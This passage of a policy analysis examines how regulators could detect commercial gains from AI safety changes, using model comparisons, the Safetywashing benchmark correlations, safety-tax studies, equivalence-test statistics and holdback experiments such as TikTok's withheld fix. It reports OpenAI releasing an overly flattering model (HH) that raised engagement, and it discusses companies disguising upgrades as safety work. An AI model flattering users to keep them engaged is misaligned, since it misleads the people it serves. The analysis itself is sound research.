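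The example assistant's crisis detector would create a more sensitive list, of everyone it classified as suicidal. The company could use the list only to change the assistant's replies, or it could also train new models on those conversations or sell advertisements for therapy. The gain could come at any time, because the company can keep the data until it finds a use for them. The money could also appear in a separate advertising business, a concern that critics raised about Apple's privacy prompt.

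Selling the company is another way to profit from the data. In the Character.AI bankruptcy, the attorneys general asked that any buyer be barred from training models on users' chats beyond what the users had validly agreed to. A company may not foresee every use of its data, but it decides what to keep. If it deletes each selfie after the age check and keeps only a note that the user is an adult, it has much less to exploit later.

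### Protection that appears to cost money

Character.AI's limits on minors look like the opposite case, in which a company gives up users to protect them. According to its statement to Fortune (2025), it first capped open-ended chats for under-18s at two hours a day, then lowered the cap until a full ban took effect by 25 November 2025. About 10% of its roughly 20 million monthly users were under 18, according to company figures in eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. The real share may have been higher, because children can lie about their age. Anand seemed to accept the loss, telling TIME that if "some users churn, then some users churn".

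Anand also had reasons to think that the loss would be small or temporary. The company kept teenagers on the service with videos and interactive stories, and he expected open-ended chats for them to return once the technology improved. He welcomed a Senate bill that would ban AI companions for minors nationwide, which would stop teenagers from moving to competitors without such limits. He told the reporter Rachel Metz that the company would eventually have made the change anyway. If so, lighter review could only have made it happen sooner. And if children could still reach the chats by entering a false birthdate, as Kentucky alleges, then the limits drove away fewer users and protected fewer children.

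It is not clear that losing these users would have cost the company money. In 2025 Character.AI spent $10 million a month on computing, while its revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million a month. Colin Adams, chief executive by the time of the bankruptcy, gave these figures in a declaration to the court, and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) summarises press coverage of the declaration. If the 2 million minors among its 20 million users were average, they used $1 million of computing a month and brought in no more than $530,000, so the company would have been at least $470,000 a month better off without them.

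This estimate is very rough. Some of the computing spending went to things other than chats, or to capacity the company would have paid for anyway, and minors may have chatted more or spent less than adults. Minors who stayed for the videos also kept using computing power. Still, a company that loses money on its average user can increase its profit by losing users, so a regulator should not accept a fall in usage as proof that the company made a sacrifice.

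Public traffic figures show no collapse either. The website had 185.5 million visits in October 2025, 181.2 million in November, 191.2 million in December and 194.4 million in January, according to Similarweb data published by DemandSage. These figures exclude the phone app and don't separate minors from adults, so they are weak evidence about the effect of the limits. Later figures would be even harder to interpret, because in 2026 the company also introduced in-app purchases, and it tightened usage restrictions for free users, as 404 Media reported.

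Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, but neither its public statement nor its court filings show that its limits protecting minors were the cause. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company's court filings acknowledge that legal costs contributed, but describe a business that was unsustainable even without them. Adams's declaration described a struggle with profitability "at all times", so the problem predated the limits.

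Meta also gave up young users, at least for a while. *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters* (Diallo, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the company paused teenagers' access to its AI characters in all its apps while it built a version that would keep to subjects such as education, sport and hobbies. A regulator measuring usage during the pause would probably have recorded a loss, but one measuring it after the new version launched might see the pause as the first step in developing a product for teenagers.

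### Evidence that could reveal each gain

The table compares four kinds of evidence. One is a holdback group, a set of randomly chosen users who do not receive a change, so that the company can compare them with users who do.

| Source of gain | Tests on the model | Holdback group | Accounts | Plans and other records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better answers | Show the improvement but not its value | Good evidence on usage and subscriptions | Show total revenue, with many causes mixed together | User research and training goals |
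| A product that needs the safeguard | Show whether the safeguard works well enough | Misses the gain if the product launches later | Show it under the other product | Good evidence, especially launch plans and public promises |
| Trust | Show whether the trust is deserved | Misses customers who join because of the company's reputation | Show new contracts but not the reason for them | Sales presentations and customers' requirements |
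| Fewer lawsuits | Show whether harmful replies fell | Lawsuits are usually too rare to compare | Show insurance premiums and money set aside for claims | Risk estimates, unless they are confidential legal advice |
| Lower running costs | Good evidence on false alarms and computing per reply | Good evidence on cost per user | Show the saving if the company records the cost separately | Budgets and staffing plans |
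| Information about users | Show little | Catches immediate uses but misses later ones | Show advertising revenue but not which data earned it | Good evidence, especially rules on keeping data and logs of who used them |

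## Comparing the model before and after the change

The easiest check for commercial benefit is to run the old and new versions of the model on the same tests and see whether anything besides safety improved. The company can do this before release, without any users, so the regulator doesn't have to wait for revenue figures. The check works best for detecting gains that come from better answers.

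### Capabilities externalities

Hendrycks and Mazeika use the term "capabilities externality" for a gain in a model's general capability that is a side effect of safety work. General capability includes accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning on typical problems. They consider a higher score on a safety measure a clearer gain in safety when general capability stays the same, because a more capable model may make fewer mistakes but can also do more damage if someone misuses it.

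Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers to measure a method's effect on its safety goal separately from its effect on general capability. One example is anomaly detection, or noticing inputs unlike those a model was trained on. Image classifiers tend to get better at this as they become more accurate, so a higher score may only reflect ordinary progress. But some methods improve anomaly detection with little change in accuracy. Hendrycks and Mazeika were worried about risk, not revenue, but a regulator could use the same two measurements to check for commercial benefit, since people pay for more capable models.

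### Measuring how far a model has moved

The EU has to decide when a modified general-purpose model counts as a new model under the AI Act. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) is an outside study published by the European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, and does not represent the Commission's position. It describes two direct measurements of the change in a model's behaviour and a set of proxies that are easier to measure.

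The first measurement is the distance between the model's capability profiles before and after the change. Each profile consists of the estimated levels the model reaches in four cognitive domains. The L1 distance adds up the differences in all the domains, while the L∞ distance takes only the largest. Suppose one update raises a model's level in one domain by 0.2, and the next update raises another domain by 0.2. The L1 distance from the original model is then 0.4, but the L∞ distance is still 0.2. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer L1 for this reason, and it would also make it harder for a company to split a large upgrade into small ones. However, both distances treat a drop of 0.4 the same as a gain of 0.4. To find a commercial benefit, the regulator would need to record whether each level rose or fell.

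The second measurement compares individual answers to multiple-choice questions, using a statistic called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose both versions get 80% of four-option questions right and give the same answer to 90% of them. By chance, they would both be right 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and would pick the same wrong option about 1.3% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3). CAPA is therefore (0.90 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or about 0.71, where 1 would mean identical answers. The total score is the same, but the model answers one question in ten differently. The full version of CAPA also uses the probability the model gives each option. Pacchiardi and colleagues favour profiles for general-purpose models because CAPA depends heavily on the choice of questions. That dependence could help a regulator who suspects an upgrade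 in one subject.

The proxies describe how much computing power, money or data the company used to modify the model, or how strongly the modification altered it. They are easy to check but hard to interpret, because some training methods achieve much more than others with the same computing power, and adding a skill to a model is much harder than removing one. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore propose applying each common method at several strengths to see whether the proxies predict the change in profile. They didn't run these experiments, and they leave all the thresholds to policymakers. Little evidence so far supports a rule such as "no review below this much computing power".

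Their approach has two other limits for this purpose. First, it measures what a model can do and leaves its propensities, or what it tends to do, for future work. Most safety training tries to change propensities. Second, it covers only the model. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't count a chat service's memory as a change to the model, because it only alters the input that the model receives. Their approach would therefore miss the example assistant's memory feature, which is worth $12 million a year. To detect it, a regulator would have to test the whole product.

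### Safety scores that follow capability

A company can also present a capability gain as progress on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) studied this problem statistically in *Safetywashing*. They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for abilities such as mathematics, reasoning and medical knowledge. They then put the scores on a common scale and calculated the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation between models, and they used its value as each model's capability score.

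They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the order is the same, 0 means there is no consistent relationship, and −1 means the order is reversed. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means safer behaviour.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
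| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get round safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

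Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to capability, so a company could raise its scores on them just by training a bigger model. A benchmark's name was a poor guide to whether it was tied to capability. One part of the bias test BBQ had a correlation of 0.77 with capability, and another part had a correlation of −0.37. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other.

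*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) supports the warning about names. It compared 56 benchmarks across 53 models and found that safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked the models quite differently. BBQ's accuracy score had more in common with reasoning tests than with other tests of bias, yet it is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model. A company could therefore report an improvement in reasoning as a reduction in bias without intending to mislead.

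The correlations can change when more models are tested. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents and at first saw an apparent trade-off between two kinds of safety. The correlation was −0.64 across seven models but 0.02 across 18.

Even a strong correlation across many models is weak evidence about the effect of one change to one model. Bigger models may score better on both truthfulness and mathematics because they had more training, but retraining an existing model for truthfulness is a different kind of change. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025), stronger alignment training raised a small Llama model's TruthfulQA score from 54.3 to 61.1, while its score on school mathematics fell from 57.0 to 54.7 and its general knowledge barely changed. A regulator relying on the correlation of 0.81 would have suspected a capability gain that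 didn't happen.

### What safety training does to capability

Direct comparisons of the same model before and after safety training are more useful, and several have found a loss of performance. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with an open reasoning model of 32 billion parameters that gave harmful answers to 60.4% of a set of harmful questions. After they trained it on 1,000 examples of short, direct refusals, harmful answers fell to 0.8%, but average accuracy on three mathematics and science tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5%. When they instead used 1,000 examples with longer reasoning, accuracy fell only to 56.3%, but the model still gave harmful answers to 30.8% of the questions.

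An earlier study found that training on this second kind of data improved reasoning on some tests. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also warns against assuming that safety always reduces usefulness, and calls for measuring both together. Most researchers in this area look for losses, because developers want to avoid them. *SAVeR²* (2026), for example, defines the safety tax as the drop in a model's reasoning score and treats any rise as zero tax. A regulator looking for commercial benefit would need to know the size of any rise.

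A large loss like the one in Huang and colleagues' first experiment is fairly good evidence that the company didn't make the change to sell better answers. A small loss or gain is much harder to interpret.

### Is a one-point gain noise?

Suppose the maker of the example assistant retrains its model to respond better to people in crisis. The share of safe replies in 500 test conversations rises from 80% to 90%. The number of coding tasks the model solves also rises, from 350 to 355 out of 500, or from 70% to 71%.

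Because both versions tried the same tasks, the regulator can focus on the tasks where their results differ. Suppose the new version solved 30 tasks that the old one failed, and failed 25 that the old one solved, for a net gain of 5 tasks in 500, or 1 percentage point. The standard error, which is how far chance alone typically moves the result, is about √55 ÷ 500, or 1.5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 3.9. If the new version improved 65 of the crisis replies and worsened 15, the same calculation gives a safety gain of roughly 7 to 13 points, which is clearly real.

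So the extra coding point may well be noise, but the test can't establish that it is. An equivalence test would require the whole interval to lie below an agreed margin, and a margin of two points would be too small here. The remedy is a longer test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *d*:

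n = 7.85 × v ÷ d²

Here *v* is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on a single question. Miller's example uses 1/9, which is close to the figure for these coding tasks. Detecting a difference of 3 points then takes about 969 questions. Detecting a difference of 1 point takes nine times as many, about 8,700, which is far more than most coding tests have.

Repeating the test also helps, because a model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, although the agent had not changed. A company that wanted to hide an upgrade could pick a lucky run of the old version and an unlucky run of the new one, so the regulator should fix the number of runs in advance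 and see all of them. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimates that comparing answers question by question and averaging repeated runs reduces the smallest detectable difference on a popular test of 164 programming problems from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

Repeating a test doesn't correct for flawed questions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, are broken. Testing many abilities also makes a false positive more likely. If a regulator compares 20 unrelated abilities and none has changed, there is still a 64% chance that at least one difference will look statistically significant.

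*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, October 2026) deals with some of these problems by calibrating the test first. Kaplan compares a model with itself, where the difference should be zero, and then with versions he has altered by known amounts. If he finds no change, he states how large a change the test could have missed. He could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points in two small open models. A single overall score would have hidden these shifts because they were concentrated in particular kinds of behaviour.

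Kaplan also found that results can depend on whether step-by-step reasoning is switched on. When he trained a reasoning model on harmful medical advice, its answers hardly changed until 90% of the training data was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same model's answers worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. He was measuring harmful tendencies, not coding ability, but a regulator should similarly test both versions at every setting customers will use.

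### Using the comparison as a screen

Even if a one-point gain on a coding test is real, its effect on revenue is not obvious. The earlier margin of 0.1% of revenue allows the example assistant to gain up to $1.2 million a year, or 5,000 subscribers. Whether one more point would attract that many people depends on what they use the assistant for and what competitors offer.

A change can also add revenue without adding any capability. An age check does this if it makes an adult service possible, and a more agreeable tone may do it by keeping people chatting for longer. Passing the comparison therefore can't prove that a change has no commercial benefit.

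The comparison is still useful as a first screen. A regulator could send changes with a clear capability gain to ordinary review and ask for other evidence about the rest. In the earlier example, 20 of the 100 changes filed as protective are disguised upgrades. The screen might flag 12 of these, along with 8 of the 80 genuine changes, either by mistake or because those 8 really do improve capability. Upgrades would then make up 8 of the remaining 80 changes, or 10% instead of 20%, but the 8 flagged genuine changes would be delayed.

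Companies could try to pass the screen by combining changes. If a safety method lowers a model's reasoning score by 7 points, the company could add an upgrade that raises it by 7 and submit a new version with an unchanged score. This matters less for subscriptions, since users get answers no better than before. It matters more if the exemption lifts a cap on computing power, because the company can reuse the upgrade technique in its next model. The regulator could make this harder by requiring the company to save a copy of the model after each stage of training, and by testing those copies too.

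## Withholding the change from some users to measure its effect

To learn whether a change makes people pay more for a model, a company can withhold it from a randomly chosen group of users and compare them with users who receive it. Tests on the model alone can't show this. AI companies already run such experiments, known as A/B tests, usually to find the version that people like and use most. A regulator could require one as evidence that a protective change brings in no money. But ruling out a small gain takes very many users, and the users from whom the change is withheld go without the protection.

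### How the experiment works

The experiment estimates how much more revenue the average user brings in with the change than without it. If the company picks the holdback group at random, the two groups will be much alike in age, income, enthusiasm and everything else. The holdback group will then behave roughly as the others would have without the change. A competitor's launch or a school holiday affects both groups, so it doesn't account for the difference between them.

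The maker of the example assistant could draw 2 million users at random, give the crisis detector to half of them and leave the other half with the old replies. Each user has to stay in the same group, on every device, until the test ends. The company then compares the two groups, including everyone it assigned, even users who cancelled, because leaving them out would hide any effect on cancellations.

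Commercial benefit covers usage, revenue and profit, so the company has to track several outcomes. Active days per month change first. Subscriptions and revenue per user are closer to what the regulator wants to know, but a satisfied free user may take months to subscribe. A crisis detector would probably have most of its effect on retention, the share of people still using or paying for the service after a set time.

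Suppose that in the third month users with the detector bring in an average of $1.012 each, and users in the holdback group bring in an average of $1.005. The estimated effect is 0.7 cents per user per month, or $8.4 million a year across 100 million users.

Before the experiment starts, the company should file a plan with the regulator that fixes the outcomes, the size of the groups, the end date, the method of analysis and the margin. Otherwise the company could stop when the results looked favourable, or report only the outcome that changed least. The company can file a plan without revealing its product publicly. In *Toxicity and User Engagement*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski (2024) registered a survey experiment publicly but kept the description of the intervention hidden until the trial ended.

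### Experiments on real products

OpenAI's test of a more agreeable ChatGPT measured the commercial effect of a change that made the product less safe. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that the company built many candidates for an April 2025 update and gave the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety to some of its users. People with one candidate, called HH internally, preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily, according to four employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH flattered users too much, but OpenAI released it on 25 April. The company began withdrawing it three days later after widespread complaints.

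OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that these small tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The tests had no good measure of flattery. Neither account gives the number of users in the test or the size of the increase in daily use.

If flattery brings people back, removing it should reduce usage, and later events at OpenAI are consistent with this. In August 2025 the company released GPT-5, which flattered users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because Turley also said the company faced its greatest competitive pressure ever, which could have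 held back usage by itself.

*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment that measured the effects of a protective change. The 742 participants installed a browser extension that recorded their activity on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. After two weeks, the extension began hiding toxic posts and comments from 391 of them, chosen at random. It did this for six weeks and removed about 7% of what they would have seen.

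Users who had toxic posts hidden from them spent 9.2% less time on Facebook than the control group. They saw 27% fewer advertisements there and 6% fewer on Twitter. The researchers estimated the lost revenue at about $440 across all participants, at the advertising prices of the time. The sample consisted of heavy desktop users, recruited mostly through Twitter advertisements, so the percentages may not hold for everyone. Still, this is fairly good evidence that hiding toxic posts can cost a platform money.

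Two much larger trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, appear to contradict it. Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, analysed 100,000 users in each trial, half of whom had a filter for offensive content. The first filter was slow because it could hide a comment only after somebody reported it, and it cut views of offensive comments by only 12%. The second scored posts as soon as people wrote them and cut views of offensive posts by 95%. They found no significant effect on visits or advertisements viewed in either trial.

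The results may be compatible, because Nextdoor's filter had much less content to remove. In the second trial, users without the filter saw roughly one offensive post in every 1,700. Removing nearly all of those posts changes the service far less than removing 7% of all content.

There is less public evidence about chatbots. *MATRI* (2026) reports a randomised comparison of two versions of a maternal health assistant. Active users sent an average of 5.3 substantive messages to the version that looks up passages before answering, and 3.6 to the other. The versions produced their answers in different ways, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of a safeguard. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) covers nine controls that protect chatbot users, but its 354 participants reported how willing they would be to engage, which may differ from what they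 would do or pay.

### Why "no significant effect" is not "no effect"

Statistical significance is the wrong test for a company that wants to show it gained nothing. A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if the effect were zero. If the data would not be surprising, the effect may be zero, or the experiment may have been too small to detect it.

In Nextdoor's second trial, for example, users with the filter viewed about 4.7% fewer advertisements than the control group. The published averages and test statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 11% to a rise of about 1.5%. Grüning and Katsaros conclude that filtering doesn't reduce engagement. They calculate that their trials could reliably detect effects as small as 0.02 standard deviations, but users differ so much in how many advertisements they see that this is about 10% of the average. They also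 ran a Bayesian test, which favoured no effect, but it used random samples of only 1,000 users, far too few to rule out a change of a few per cent.

The crisis detector's estimated gain of $8.4 million is just as uncertain. With 1 million users in each group, the 95% interval runs from a loss of about $6 million a year to a gain of about $23 million, so the company could truthfully report that it found no statistically significant effect on revenue.

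A rule that accepts "no significant effect" as evidence of no commercial benefit gives companies an incentive to run small experiments, which are more likely to miss a real benefit. For example, the memory feature adds 1% to revenue, or $12 million a year, but an experiment with 10,000 users in each group would fail to find a significant effect about 95% of the time.

In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, almost always based on a non-significant result. He recommends equivalence tests, which reverse the burden of proof. The researcher chooses a margin in advance, assumes the true effect is at least that large, and rejects that assumption only if the data would be surprising under it. Drug researchers developed this approach, sometimes to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one.

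### Deriving the number of users

The calculation needs the variance of revenue, which measures how much users differ in what they pay. For the example assistant, 5% of users pay $20 a month and the rest pay nothing, so the mean is $1 and the variance is 0.05 × 19² + 0.95 × 1² = 19.

Call the number of users in each group *n* and the margin *m*. The standard error of the difference between the groups is

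SE = √(2 × 19 ÷ n)

The regulator wants at most a 5% chance of passing a change whose true effect is as large as the margin, *m*. The change therefore passes only if the estimated difference stays between −*m* and +*m* even after the company adds or subtracts 1.645 standard errors (SE) to allow for chance. This means the estimate must be within *m* − 1.645 SE of zero.

The company wants a 90% chance of passing if the change really has no effect. In that case the estimate will fall within 1.645 standard errors of zero 90% of the time. Both conditions hold if *m* is at least 3.29 standard errors, and substituting the formula for SE gives

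n = 2 × 3.29² × 19 ÷ m² ≈ 411 ÷ m²

Because mean revenue is $1, *m* is also a fraction of revenue. A margin of 1%, worth $12 million a year, requires 411 ÷ 0.01², or about 4.1 million users per group. The margin of 0.1% used earlier, worth $1.2 million a year, requires 411 million per group. The assistant has only 100 million users. Dividing all of them into two equal groups can establish a margin of about 0.29%, or $3.4 million a year.

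If the regulator does not care whether the change loses money, it can drop the lower limit. This reduces 411 to about 325, but a 0.1% margin still requires 325 million users per group. Usage is easier to test, because people differ less in how often they use a service than in what they pay. If users are active for an average of 10 days a month, with a standard deviation of 8, a 0.1% margin requires about 14 million users per group.

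The right size for the margin can't be determined by statistics alone. According to *baymedr*, a paper on software for such tests, experts in the field should set the margin or it should follow regulatory guidelines. If a regulator chose 0.1% because it sounded strict, this simple comparison couldn't provide the required evidence for the example assistant.

### The same problem in advertising

Advertisers have long had trouble measuring small effects on revenue. In *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2013) studied 25 experiments by large American retailers and financial firms. Most of the experiments reached more than a million people. In a typical retail campaign, customers spent an average of $7, with a standard deviation of $75. The advertisements cost 14 cents per customer and had to raise sales by 35 cents per customer to earn a 25% return.

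A 35-cent effect is hard to detect amid that much variation. With 200,000 customers, an experiment would miss this profitable campaign 74% of the time, though 2 million would usually be enough. The median 95% confidence interval for the return on investment was about 100 percentage points wide. The median retail experiment would have had to be 61 times larger to distinguish a 10% return from no return.

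The regulator needs more precision than the advertisers did, because it wants to rule out a rise of 0.1%, whereas the retail campaign had to raise sales by 5% to succeed. But subscription revenue varies less than retail sales. The standard deviation of sales in these experiments was typically about ten times the mean, compared with 4.4 times for the example assistant's revenue. If the assistant's revenue varied as much as the retailers' sales, ruling out a 0.1% rise would take more than 2 billion users per group.

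Each extra month of the experiment adds little new information about the differences between users, because a subscriber who pays $20 this month will probably pay $20 next month.

### Using past spending

Because subscriptions are steady, past spending can also help make the estimate more precise. Most of the variation in revenue comes from the difference between people who pay and people who don't, and the company already knows who was paying before the experiment. It can use that to predict each user's spending and then compare how far the two groups depart from the predictions. If the correlation between past and present spending is *r*, the remaining variance is 1 − *r*² times the original.

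Suppose that 95% of the people who subscribed before the experiment are still paying in the measured month, and that new subscribers replace the rest. The correlation is then about 0.95, which leaves a tenth of the variance. Testing to a margin of 0.1% then takes about 42 million users per group instead of 411 million. The company has enough users for that, but it would have to withhold the detector from nearly half of them.

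This advantage shrinks over time. If 5% of subscribers leave each month, the correlation falls to about 0.72 by the sixth month, and the company again needs 197 million users per group.

Results from Nextdoor suggest that past data can help a lot, but doesn't always. In the first trial, comparing each group's advertisement views with its views in the month before roughly halved the standard error, about the same improvement as having almost four times as many users. In the second trial, this comparison didn't reduce the standard error at all. Views had varied even more before the trial than during it, so subtracting the earlier figures added noise. Using those figures to predict later views would probably have worked better.

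### Testing only the affected users

A crisis detector doesn't affect most users during the month of the test. Suppose 0.5% of users, or 500,000 people, trigger it, and one in five of them is really in crisis. The 99.5% who don't trigger it add noise to the comparison but no information about the detector's direct effect. The company can leave them out and, among the 500,000, compare those who received the change with those who didn't.

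Across the whole service, a margin of 0.1% is a tenth of a cent per user per month. If the entire effect falls on 0.5% of users, that comes to 20 cents for each of them, or 20% of their average revenue. Assuming they pay as other users do, the formula gives 411 ÷ 0.2², or about 10,300 users per group, which makes the experiment feasible and fairly small, when it would be impossible across the whole service.

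That figure assumes the change has no effect. The detector in the earlier example earns $600,000 a year by keeping subscribers, which is half the margin. Because this effect leaves less room below the margin, the test would need about 32,500 affected users per group to give the detector a 90% chance of passing.

Nextdoor's first trial used this method. The company enrolled members and assigned them to a group only when they opened a discussion containing a comment that the filter could hide. An AI company would similarly have to run its detector on both groups, because otherwise it couldn't tell which holdback users would have triggered it. The company would then know which holdback users seemed suicidal and still give them the old replies.

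The method also assumes that the detector affects only the people who trigger it. A parent who pays for the service because it has a detector may never trigger it, and the company would leave that parent out of the comparison.

### Effects that an experiment misses

A short trial will miss gains that build up slowly. If the memory feature wins its 50,000 subscribers evenly over a year, only about 4,200 will have joined after a month. Those subscribers are worth $1 million a year, so the measured gain would be below the $1.2 million margin even if the company could measure revenue perfectly. OpenAI recognised a related problem after withdrawing HH. In a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and not on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

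Novelty can distort the result in either direction. People may try a new feature for a week and then forget it, or they may resent a usage limit at first and later get used to it. The company can check for this by reporting the effect for each week. If the effect is still growing or shrinking in the last week, the trial was too short.

Some effects also outlast the change. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which people who gave up AI for a time said they were still using it less two weeks after they were free to resume. A daily limit on chatting is much milder than giving up AI, but it might change habits in a similar way. If it does, a company that counted usage only while the limit applied would miss part of the loss.

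Users can also influence each other across the two groups. In the browser experiment, people who saw fewer toxic posts wrote less toxic posts, and the average toxicity of what they wrote fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. If a platform hid toxic posts from half its users, the other half would see some of the milder posts that the first half wrote. The groups would become more alike, and the experiment would understate the effect.

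Conversations with an assistant are relatively private, but family members and classmates discuss them, so the change can also affect users from whom it was withheld. The company could reduce this problem by assigning whole households or schools to one group. However, people in the same school tend to behave alike, so the company would need more users to measure the effect with the same precision.

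The experiment's most serious omission is the change's effect on the company's reputation. When the maker of the example assistant announces its crisis detector, users in both groups hear about it. If the announcement makes them all more loyal, revenue rises equally in both groups and the estimated effect is zero. The experiment also can't measure how many people join because of the announcement, since the company assigns them to a group only after they join. The school district that would pay $2.4 million a year for a service with a detector would not appear in the comparison.

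A bad reputation can also reduce revenue, as OpenAI found with HH, its flattering model. Test users liked it, and the complaints and ridicule came after the general release. A company could try to measure such effects by announcing a feature in some cities before others, but the news would quickly spread.

Finally, small gains add up. Ten changes that each raise revenue by 0.09% would all pass a margin of 0.1%, but together they would bring in about $10.8 million a year. OpenAI's early assessment of HH was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may together have caused the flattery. Withholding all ten changes from one group of users would measure the combined effect, but it would also leave those users without any new protection for as long as the test lasted.

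### Denying protection to the holdback group

TikTok ran an experiment much like the one a regulator might require. In 2021 it changed its algorithm to stop flooding users with harmful content, but kept about 15 million people, 10% of its US users, on the old version for up to a year. The company wanted to know whether the safer feed was less "sticky", according to a confidential document obtained by Bloomberg and described in *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026). The holdback group included a 16-year-old boy whose feed repeatedly showed him videos about suicide and self-harm. He died by suicide in February 2022. Nobody can know whether the safer version would have prevented his death.

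New York's attorney general has since added the experiment to a lawsuit against TikTok, accusing it of making the service "less safe by design" for these users. *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (Carville and Mekelburg, 2026) reports that the company confirms running tests in which some users keep the original version, but denies that this makes the platform less safe for them. *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026) reports that two senators criticised the company for withholding protection to learn about its "financial bottom-line". A rule that required proof of no commercial benefit could oblige AI companies to withhold protections from some users too.

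New York also alleges that TikTok gave thousands of users, including children, safety tools that didn't work. *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Jones, 2026) mentions a tool for resetting recommendations, which people use to escape harmful content. A placebo is scientifically useful because it separates the effect of protection from the effect of feeling protected. But these users had asked for help, and if the allegation is true, TikTok let them believe they had received it.

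Holdback groups have a reasonable defence. Before a trial, nobody may know whether a protective change works. The crisis detector could annoy people it flags by mistake, or drive away people in crisis who would have kept talking. Ordinary review also delays the change for everyone. With 100,000 users in crisis each month, a three-month review leaves 300,000 monthly cases with the old replies, while a 10% holdback group over the same period leaves 30,000. If a change can skip review only by being tested with a holdback group, most people in crisis are better off.

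This defence is strongest while the company is still learning whether the detector protects people, and finding that out may not take many users. The earlier test needed only 500 conversations to show a clear improvement in the replies. Measuring effects on what users do next would take more people, but probably fewer than ruling out a 0.1% gain in revenue. Once the company knows that the detector helps, the holdback group serves only to measure revenue, and its users bear the risk while the company gets faster approval for its changes.

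Withholding the detector from fewer people makes the experiment less precise. The table gives the smallest margin that an experiment on all 100 million users of the example assistant could establish, assuming that the detector has no effect on revenue. The column on past spending assumes that 95% of earlier subscribers are still paying.

| Share held back | People in crisis without the detector each month | Margin, simple comparison | Margin, using past spending | Margin, affected users only |
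|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 0.29% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 0.48% | 0.15% | 0.03% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 1.4% | 0.46% | 0.10% |

Comparing only the affected users makes a 1% holdback group nearly as informative as withholding the detector from half of all users and adjusting for past spending. If the detector earns $600,000 a year, the company would have to withhold it from about 3.4% of affected users to detect that gain, including about 3,400 people in crisis. A regulator would have to decide whether estimating the revenue justifies the risk to them.

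With a staggered release, no one goes without the change for long. The company could give the detector to a random quarter of its users every two weeks, so that everyone has it after six weeks. If its engineers need to release the detector gradually anyway to watch for faults, the experiment adds no delay. Nextdoor introduced its first filter in five waves over about two months. But the comparison ends when the last users receive the change, so it can't measure whether the change leads people to subscribe or stay subscribed months later.

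The company can protect the holdback group in other ways. It could give everyone the number of a crisis line and test only the more elaborate replies. It could exclude users it knows to be minors, and end the experiment early if the holdback group is clearly coming to more harm. An ethics board could check these arrangements if it sees them before users are enrolled. Yale University's board approved both Nextdoor studies months after the company had enrolled the users.

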